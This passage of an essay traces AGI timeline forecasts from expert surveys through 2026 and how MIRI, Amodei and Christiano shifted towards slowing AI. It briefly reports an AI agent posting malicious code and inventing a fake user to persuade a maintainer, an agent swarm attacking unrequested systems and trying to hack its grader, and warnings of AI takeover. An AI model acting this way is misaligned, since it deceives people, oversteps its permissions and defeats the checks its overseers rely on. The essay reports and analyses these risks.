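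Comparing Yudkowsky with his younger self avoids some of these problems. In December 2002, around the time he turned towards safety, he wrote that he would welcome research on making people more intelligent if someone paid at least $100 million a year for it. Nobody was paying, he said, and "Moore's Law goes on ticking." As late as 2005 he seems to have thought that a very small team could build AGI. So he still felt short of time when he decided that the theory of Friendly AI had to come first. He changed his plan because he had changed his mind about what a superintelligence would do if nobody worked out how to make it friendly.

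## How have the expected dates held up?

In December 2026, no AI could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, the milestone Müller and Bostrom had asked about in 2012 and 2013. It was therefore still unclear which of the early forecasts was best. But AI was already doing things that most researchers had expected to take decades, and some careful forecasters thought the rest might follow within a year or two. If it does, the later medians of the early 2010s were far too late. The forecasts themselves may still have been reasonable, because many of them included a real chance of early dates.

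### The surveys after 2013

The later surveys were much bigger and went to people who had published at leading machine learning conferences, regardless of their interest in general AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023. All three asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", assuming no major disruption to science. That is a much higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019, which set a somewhat lower bar for most respondents.

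| Survey | When | People | What the AI can do | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | – | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, new respondents | 2019 | 296 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median worker | – | 2060 |
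| Zhang and colleagues, people asked twice | 2016, then 2019 | 49 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | – | 2062, then 2076 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | About 700 | The same | 2029 | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 | The same | 2027 | 2047 |

The 50% date moved about twenty years further into the future between 2013 and 2016, then stayed near 2060 until 2022. The harder definition and the absence of AGI conference attendees must each explain some of that shift.

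Zhang and colleagues got cleaner evidence by asking some people the same question twice. They wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016 and matched 49 of the replies to earlier answers. As a group, these 49 people moved their expected date from 2062 to 2076, so the wait they expected grew from 46 years in 2016 to 57 in 2019. With so few people, the change wasn't statistically significant and could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that experts felt AI was getting closer.

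Researchers had come to expect AI to do some particular tasks much sooner, although their overall timelines had not shortened. In 2016 they gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 they gave it an even chance by 2034.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the expected date for AI to be able to do every task moved thirteen years earlier. The dates for the 32 specific tasks that appeared in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

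### Decades from a change of wording

Grace and colleagues asked some of the 2023 respondents about occupations instead of tasks. These respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers by 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. In 2022 the gap was 104 years. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and Grace and colleagues didn't know why they weren't. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed. The question about occupations also came after several others, including one that asked people to name a job likely to be among the last that machines could do.

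The form of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents named the years by which they would give AI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. The headline date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight.

Müller and Bostrom had asked respondents only for years, so the fairest comparison with their 2040 is the 17-year answer from 2023. That answer also gives 2040, even after ten years of rapid progress, although researchers were now imagining a far more capable machine.

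The surveyors must also turn each person's three answers into a curve and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues get 2061 and Zhang and colleagues get 2058, a small difference compared with the others. The gap between the answers for tasks and for occupations is larger than the gap between Yudkowsky's median and Shulman's, which is a reason not to treat any one of these medians as accurate to within a decade.

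### What AI could do by late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of mostly software tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that rate continued, the horizon *m* months later would be

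27 × 2<sup>*m*/3.6</sup> hours.

It would reach a working month after about nine months and a working year of 2,000 hours after about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028.

There are good reasons not to read this as a date for human-level AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Models' time horizons could therefore grow from three minutes to thirty much more easily than from thirty minutes to five hours. Some of the earlier growth came easily for this reason, but the growth since March 2025 did not, because models had already passed the easy range.

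*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so at METR's doubling rate, real work would lag benchmarks by a year and a half. But Naam found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the lag could be far longer.

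AI was also weaker on tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models on them.

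One result suggests a broader cause. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, discuss how well OpenAI's models predict text before that further training. The models' error, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. However, the test text came from OpenAI's own codebase, so this too is mostly evidence about programming.

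### 2027 or 2050?

The forecasts made in 2026 disagree by more than twenty years. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is at the early end. It predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, at which point a company would rather have its AI researchers and no people than the world's best human researchers and no AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

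These dates had moved quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected AI soonest, had put the chance of the superhuman researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

The biggest reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given that less than a 4% chance. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate,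 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) agrees that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than expected, but is less sure what will follow. The doubling at Anthropic counts against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would already be holding AI researchers back, though the shortage could still become serious later.

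A panel of experts polled in April and May 2026 gave dates at the late end of the range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system, with a limit on its running cost, that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The median expert said 2050, and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, said 2047. Both dates assume that AGI comes before 2100. Panellists were predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which might be some time after it arrived. That delay could explain a few years of the difference from the AI Futures Project, but hardly two decades. The panel's definition is also in some respects easier to meet than "better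 than top experts at virtually all tasks".

The panel's recent record is a reason to distrust the 2050 date. Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Many of the forecasts came from this panel, of which Todd is a member. Most panellists expected AI to manage three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year, but it had scored 94% by September. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

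Mathematics produced the largest errors. In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey expected AI to need another 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that more than a thousand researchers gave a median answer of about 2054 to a similar question in December 2024. In October 2026, Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, the previous month, though formal validation could take several years.

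Forecasters didn't underestimate everything. Most expected no large effects on employment or economic output by late 2026, and there were none, which matters for a definition based on outperforming professionals across the economy. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that METR's longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after a new model had reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered that forecast much too low. METR's figure in November was 27 hours. METR had changed its tasks since the forecast, so the comparison is rough, but the original forecast no longer looks bad.

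Todd's results are a strong reason to expect AI earlier than the panel's median, though they don't show how much earlier. Most of the forecasts Todd could score were about benchmarks, and the two groups seem to disagree about how far doing well on benchmarks is from being able to do most people's jobs.

### Wrong medians and bad distributions

Half of all events should come before a good forecaster's median, and some should come long before it. If the probability rises in a straight line between Müller and Bostrom's 10% date of 2022 and their 50% date of 2040, their respondents gave human-level AI a chance of

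10% + (5/18) × 40% ≈ 21%

by 2027. So if human-level AI arrives in 2027, their median will have been thirteen years late, but they will have given the outcome about one chance in five. That isn't an embarrassing forecast. Nor does it count against them that AI failed to arrive by 2022, which they thought 90% likely. If AI arrives in 2050 instead, their median was ten years early and their distribution still looks fine.

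If human-level AI arrived early, the 2022 respondents' forecasts would look worse. They had seen another decade of progress, yet they gave their version of human-level AI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2029. Their stricter definition must explain some of that low estimate.

Shulman's median of 2083 has held up less well. It will be closer than Yudkowsky's 2035 only if AI arrives after 2059. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 is 15 years from Yudkowsky's and 33 from Shulman's. But Shulman published only a tentative median, and how bad his forecast was depends on how much probability he gave to early dates. The table is based on the assumption that each man was two-thirds sure the true wait would be within some factor of his median wait, with probabilities following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

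| Two-thirds sure of being within | Yudkowsky's chance of AI by 2030 | Shulman's chance of AI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 1.5 | 26% | 0.02% |
| A factor of 2 | 35% | 2% |
| A factor of 3 | 41% | 10% |

Under the widest of these distributions, AI in 2030 would have surprised Shulman but not refuted his forecast, whereas under the narrowest he would have all but ruled it out. Yudkowsky described both ranges as very wide, so the last row is probably the fairest. In that row, AI by 2030 would favour Yudkowsky's forecast over Shulman's by about four to one, which is useful but not overwhelming evidence.

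It would be even weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's method, since he gave no calculation for 2035 and had earlier expected superhuman AI around 2008 or 2010. He was also forecasting an intelligence explosion, which may not follow immediately after human-level AI.

Muehlhauser's limits were about how sure a person could reasonably be in 2013, so no arrival date can directly refute them. His limit on confidence that AI would arrive late has held up well. It required giving AI more than a 30% chance of arriving within a century, which ruled out confidently forecasting Aaronson's few thousand years or the slower of Hanson's extrapolations.

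The limit on how early to expect AI is harder to defend. It allowed less than a 70% chance of AI by 2043, which ruled out Legg's 2009 forecast of a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Legg's forecast now looks the best of all the early ones. Still, following the limit would have done a forecaster little harm, since it allowed a 65% chance of AI by 2030. And Legg's record doesn't prove that his confidence was justified, because other people had been just as confident about dates that passed without AI.

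### Which reasons for late dates failed?

Shulman expected hardware progress to slow dramatically during the century. It still might, but it was a mistake to infer that AI would slow down with it. Cheap computing did matter. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what would have happened if each of five inputs had been halved over the previous decade, and they thought a smaller fall in computing costs would have hurt progress most. But a company can also get more computing power by buying more chips, and AI companies became rich enough to buy many more. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. In 2009, the AGI-09 respondents had thought that research funding of $100 billion a year would bring their dates forward by only a few years.

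Progress in separate subfields was another poor guide. Hanson's extrapolations assumed a constant speed, but the speed changed. Most of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time there than in the first. The subfields didn't stay separate either, because general-purpose language models came to write programs, prove theorems and summarise documents without a different research programme for each. Shulman had also thought AI might need decades to match people even at many tasks far easier than general intelligence. Thirteen years later, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics but still couldn't do most ordinary jobs.

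Selection bias was, in principle, a sound reason to expect AI later than AGI researchers predicted. But if AI arrives by the mid-2030s, a reader who moved the researchers' dates later, by up to the two decades that AI Impacts allowed for this bias, would have made a fairly good forecast worse.

It is still unclear whether AI will need the new mathematical insights Muehlhauser expected. Developers have made a lot of progress by giving similar methods more computing power, more data and more training on problems with checkable answers. If AI can also learn to choose research directions and judge weak arguments this way, fewer insights were missing than he expected. If AI masters METR's checkable tasks but still struggles with the ones that require judgement, something important may still be missing, and nobody knows how to predict when it will be found.

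Physical work could also cause delay. Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions" includes builders, nurses and cooks, while the Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical tasks. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, sooner than they expected it to prove theorems good enough for the best mathematics journals.

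A war or other disaster could still interrupt research, and so could a decision to stop, which Muehlhauser had called "disinclination". The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in its dates for 2027.

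## What happened to the strategy as the expected dates moved closer?

MIRI had been moving its expected dates for AGI closer since 2017, and for several years it responded by trying to do research faster. In 2023, when most of its researchers expected AGI within ten years, it gave up the research-first strategy and began asking governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's earlier response makes the 2023 change weaker evidence that the strategy had depended on long timelines.

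The original plan was based on the inequality *S* + *R* < *T*. If AI seems nearer, *T* falls. If research goes badly, planners have to raise *R*, their estimate of how many years the theory needs. If politicians and the public become more willing to listen, deliberately delaying *T* looks more realistic than it did in 2013. MIRI experienced all three changes, but at different times.

### Nearer dates, faster research

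Early in 2017, senior staff at MIRI concluded that short timelines were more likely than they had thought, according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*. Money and talent were flowing into AI, and groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI openly aimed to build AGI. DeepMind's AlphaGo had gone in a few months from being unable to beat the weakest professional Go players to dominating the strongest. It did this without a new conceptual breakthrough, and MIRI lowered its estimate of how many breakthroughs were still needed. The change was modest, since MIRI's researchers still disagreed about dates and their combined estimate left a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035.

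If time was short, few new organisations would enter the field before AGI arrived, so MIRI paid more attention to its relations with the existing ones. It also favoured research that could produce results sooner and would apply to systems resembling current machine learning. It kept its more exploratory work private, partly to avoid helping researchers working on AI capabilities. This followed the old advice not to speed up AI, and MIRI did not propose slowing anyone else down.

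Nate Soares had succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director in 2015. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) wrote that "haste is essential", because the speed of recent progress had alarmed many of his colleagues. MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to the methods behind modern machine learning. It had previously known how to use only an unusual kind of mathematician, but good engineers could also contribute to the new projects, so MIRI hoped to speed up its research by hiring. Soares still expected some of the work to have serial depth, meaning that people couldn't clear up some confusions about alignment (the newer name for the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) until they had cleared up others.

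MIRI also began keeping most of its results secret unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares said researchers thought more freely in private and saved time by not explaining half-finished ideas. He also worried about helping capabilities research, though less so if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, because then nobody would have time to turn MIRI's ideas into more powerful systems. MIRI's staff disagreed about when AGI would arrive, so he didn't want a policy that was safe only if timelines were short.

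Soares said explicitly that MIRI was not doing outreach, because plenty of other people were and he thought MIRI was better at research. He considered it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion before anyone built AGI. At this stage, MIRI was responding to nearer expected dates by focusing more on research and withdrawing further from public life.

### When the research failed

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. The slow pace was part of the problem, because alignment looked very difficult and AGI might arrive before the work was finished. The expected date therefore contributed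 to the decision, since someone who expected AGI in 2083 might have seen the same results as a slow start.

Signs of trouble had appeared earlier, when MIRI was making real progress but not much on the parts of the problem that sound closest to Friendly AI. In its 2017 update, MIRI scored its progress in several areas from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Work on reasoning about uncertain mathematical statements scored 5 in both 2015 and 2016. Work on giving an AI the right values scored 1 and then 2, and work on making AI tolerate errors scored 1 in both years, when Soares had predicted 3.

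More money hadn't solved this problem. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, up from a budget of $1.65 million in 2015, an increase of about 35% a year. In 2020 it also received its largest grant to date, $7.7 million over two years from Open Philanthropy, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

MIRI responded by looking for better research. It considered housing several approaches, committing to an entirely new one or reusing ideas from the old one. A year later Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. For about two years, MIRI's leaders expected AI fairly soon and had lost faith in their main research, yet they did not make slowing AI down their strategy. They may just have needed time to change direction, but these years suggest that short timelines and failed research were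 not enough on their own to prompt that change.

### Thinking about slowing down

In December 2022 Katja Grace of AI Impacts published the essay "Let's think about slowing down AI". She wrote that people worried about extinction usually agreed not to speed AI up but dismissed the idea of actively slowing it. She thought they were applying different standards of ambition, because they were willing to spend fifteen years trying to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness but rejected a slowdown because it meant coordinating a lot of people. She wasn't sure that anyone should slow AI research, but she thought the idea was probably good and deserved serious consideration.

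Grace also doubted that economic pressure makes technologies inevitable. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to develop it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

A common objection was that if careful people slowed down, a less careful country or company would build AI first. Grace replied with a simple game in which two sides each have ten units of wealth and choose whether to spend one unit to build AI. If only one side builds it, that side takes the other's ten. But if either side builds it, both lose everything with probability *p*. The table gives one side's average gain or loss.

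| | The other side doesn't build | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| Don't build | 0 | −10 |
| Build | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |

Whatever the other side does, a side does better by building if *p* is below 45% and by not building if *p* is above 90%. Between those values, each side should copy the other, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other not to build. Grace worked through the case of 50%. She made up the numbers, and real governments don't know *p*, but the game shows that having a rival isn't automatically a reason to race. The argument is the same whether AI is ten years away or fifty.

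Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that computers and algorithms would keep improving during a slowdown, which could make it easier for a later AI to take over. He also thought restrictions would tend to hit the companies that cared about safety, since companies that dismissed talk of AGI could claim they were only building powerful tools. And he preferred to spend his limited time on making alignment techniques work. To another reader, public persuasion looked hopeless because friends and family thought the whole subject was crazy. Someone else asked how hard AI companies would lobby against a slowdown, and thought things "could be okay" if they supported it or at least didn't oppose it.

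Many more people began discussing the question after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading companies did not pause. Yudkowsky argued in TIME that six months was far too little and called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, enforced by international agreement.

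### From research to a worldwide halt

The reaction surprised MIRI. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, according to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a US Senate forum, which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday.

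MIRI now put policy and communications ahead of research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood the problem far better. If they wouldn't agree, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose a halt later. In its communications strategy that May, MIRI wrote that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown of work on the most advanced AI systems would prevent disaster.

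Bourgon wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected and made them more pessimistic. But he added, "We already had short timelines". In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers that autumn, the median estimate of the time until AGI was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. Bourgon attributed the change of strategy to MIRI's falling hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and its rising hope of influencing the public and governments. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives the same two reasons. Bourgon still thought the policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan looked worse to him.

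| When | What MIRI did | Nearer dates | Disappointing research | A readier public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Favoured research that might pay off sooner | Main reason | Not a stated reason | Not a stated reason |
| 2018 | Recruited engineers and kept most results secret | Added urgency | No, the work looked promising | No, MIRI left outreach to others |
| 2020 | Gave up its main project and looked for another | Made slow progress look worse | Main reason | Not a stated reason |
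| 2023 | Put policy and communications first | Made some staff more pessimistic | Main reason | Main reason |

The causes are hardest to separate in 2023, because the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 made AI seem closer and also drew public attention. In the discussion of the update, someone apparently from MIRI wrote that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, and that premise also involves a deadline.

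However, Soares and Yudkowsky had become so pessimistic about the difficulty of alignment that the date may not have mattered much to them. They thought people shouldn't attempt technical alignment until they had become more intelligent, perhaps through brain emulation. Muehlhauser had considered this possibility in 2013 and doubted it. Anyone who agrees with Soares and Yudkowsky has a reason to want a halt, unless the enhancement is likely to arrive before AGI. One reader of MIRI's update on the Effective Altruism Forum thought brain emulation was infeasible on current AGI timelines and saw this as an argument for working on a pause.

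Some people thought MIRI was giving up on research too easily. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague of Bourgon's, added a dissent to the update, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run and that MIRI could support regulation by working on safety standards. A reader thought a technical solution within ten years was still possible, since perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach. If the number is that small, MIRI's failure is fairly weak evidence about how hard the problem is.

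Yudkowsky and Soares took their case to general readers in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that governments should agree to stop anyone from building it.

### Research inside the AI companies

Many others continued to put research first, and there were far more of them than in 2013. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put the number of alignment researchers at about 300 in 2023, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on capabilities. Much of the work had moved from independent institutes to the companies building AI. By 2026, Google had a vice-president for AI safety and alignment, and Meta had a director of alignment and risk. FHI, the other early centre of the research-first strategy, closed in 2024.

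Yudkowsky predicted in 2013 that even thirty years later, nobody would be working on how an AI should acquire its goals. People were working on it within a decade, although in 2024 MIRI thought that most of the field was avoiding the core difficulties. At OpenAI, Christiano helped invent the best-known alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Field (2026) writes in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton now regard it as a temporary fix, because a model learns to get a high score but not necessarily to help people.

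### Having AI do the safety research

With so few researchers and so little time, AI companies hoped AI systems would do much of the safety research. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and set a goal of solving the main technical problems within four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders left.

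The idea persisted after the team ended. In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board and was speaking as a private citizen. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thought better grading of AI systems' work would help for the next few generations of models, but he gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope was that AI systems would solve the problem during the intelligence explosion.

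This is close to what Karnofsky had suggested in 2013, when he proposed waiting for better AI to help with the work. It could make up for lost years, but only if AI speeds up safety research by more than it speeds up capabilities research. Suppose that at the human pace safety research still needs *R* years and capabilities research needs *C* years, and that AI makes them *a* and *b* times faster. Safety research finishes first if

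*R*/*a* < *C*/*b*.

If AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research by the same factor, it doesn't change which finishes first. Suppose safety research needs 25 more years and capabilities research needs 10. If AI makes both ten times faster, safety research takes two and a half years and capabilities research takes one, so the dangerous system still arrives before the safety research is done.

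A deliberate delay becomes much more useful in these conditions. Delaying capabilities research for eighteen months would give safety research time to catch up, which would take fifteen years at the human pace. This assumes that safety researchers can use the faster AI during the delay, and that their work doesn't depend on slow experiments or on people taking time to understand the results.

The main objection to the plan is that people have to trust the AI's research before they know how to make the AI trustworthy. An AI that has learned to satisfy its graders might produce a safety argument that looks convincing but is wrong. In his November lectures, Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. Field reports that the agent then invented another user to persuade the project's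 maintainer that the code was reasonable.

People could begin with AI systems too weak to do much damage, and checking an idea is often easier than thinking of it. This approach works best for research with clear tests. METR's November results suggested that AI was weaker at tasks whose answers are hard to check, and much of the theory MIRI wanted is hard to check. Yudkowsky had raised much the same objection with Karnofsky in 2013.

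### Asking for more time

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to control them. To have the option of buying time, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this work. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that going slower would help, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

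Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that such a swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

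He also thought pausing had made little sense in 2023, asking, "What would you do with the extra time?" The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compared studying alignment on them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But he thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models available when he spoke, and that another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

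Karnofsky had made a similar case for experiments in 2013. Amodei, who was there, now used the same argument to call for a delay. Less time remained for research as AI came closer, but he thought each extra year would be worth more. His proposal still centres on research, but slows AI development to allow time for it.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a speed limit on AI improving itself. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. On the same day, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI could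 surpass people before companies proved their safeguards.

If AI made safety research ten times faster, 90 days would equal about two and a half years of research at the human pace, and 14 days would equal nearly five months. Both are far less than Muehlhauser's 50 to 150 years. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He didn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, he expected great benefits from it, and he believed careful companies could build it safely. MIRI rejected that last belief, so it wanted a halt with no fixed end.

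### The case against slowing

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar, opposed Amodei's laws more than the slowdown itself. In September he said that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down whenever they liked without asking for anything in return. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he thought companies' liability for harmful products should keep AI safe and opposed requiring them to seek approval. After the second essay, Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", or shaping rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

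The suspicion is reasonable, since a company near the front can gain from rules that hold back its competitors. But under Sacks's alternative, as the letter's signatories described, a company that slows down alone may lose its place to one that doesn't. Liability also offers no remedy for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue. Amodei wanted to keep liability and add regulation. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas, which is an odd request from someone mainly seeking protection.

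Other critics thought Amodei was asking for too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed many of the proposals but considered Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He also thought the company was encouraging everyone to race by competing to lead the industry. He agreed with Amodei that the United States was far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

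In 2022, a reader asked how hard AI companies would lobby against a slowdown. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) gave a partial answer in September, reporting that the companies' leaders were publicly asking for a slowdown, although neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano's position had changed more than Amodei's. In 2013 he had defended economic growth against Yudkowsky's worries about AI. In November 2026, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he warned of a high risk that AI systems would take over within three years, leaving people unable to stop them. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued at full speed, according to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. He told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, and that the chance of superintelligence within that year was about one in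 three without a slowdown.

Christiano wanted AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If a company built a superintelligence first and then paused because it looked dangerous, China might steal the system and carry on. So he thought companies should slow down before the most dangerous stage, while they still could.

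Amodei and Christiano both called for slowing down when they thought extremely powerful AI might be very close. This is stronger evidence than MIRI's history that expected dates affect strategy, but it isn't conclusive. In August 2023 Amodei said AI comparable to a well-educated person might be two or three years away, yet he still thought a pause made little sense. By 2026 he also had a dangerous incident to point to, models worth studying, and rivals who might agree to slow down with him. Christiano's argument depended on poor security as well as the date.

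The effect of the expected dates is difficult to isolate because almost no one kept expecting AI to arrive late while their research failed and the public grew more worried. The nearest example is a MIRI researcher who still expected AGI to be 52 years away in the 2023 poll, but MIRI did not report what that person thought of the new strategy.
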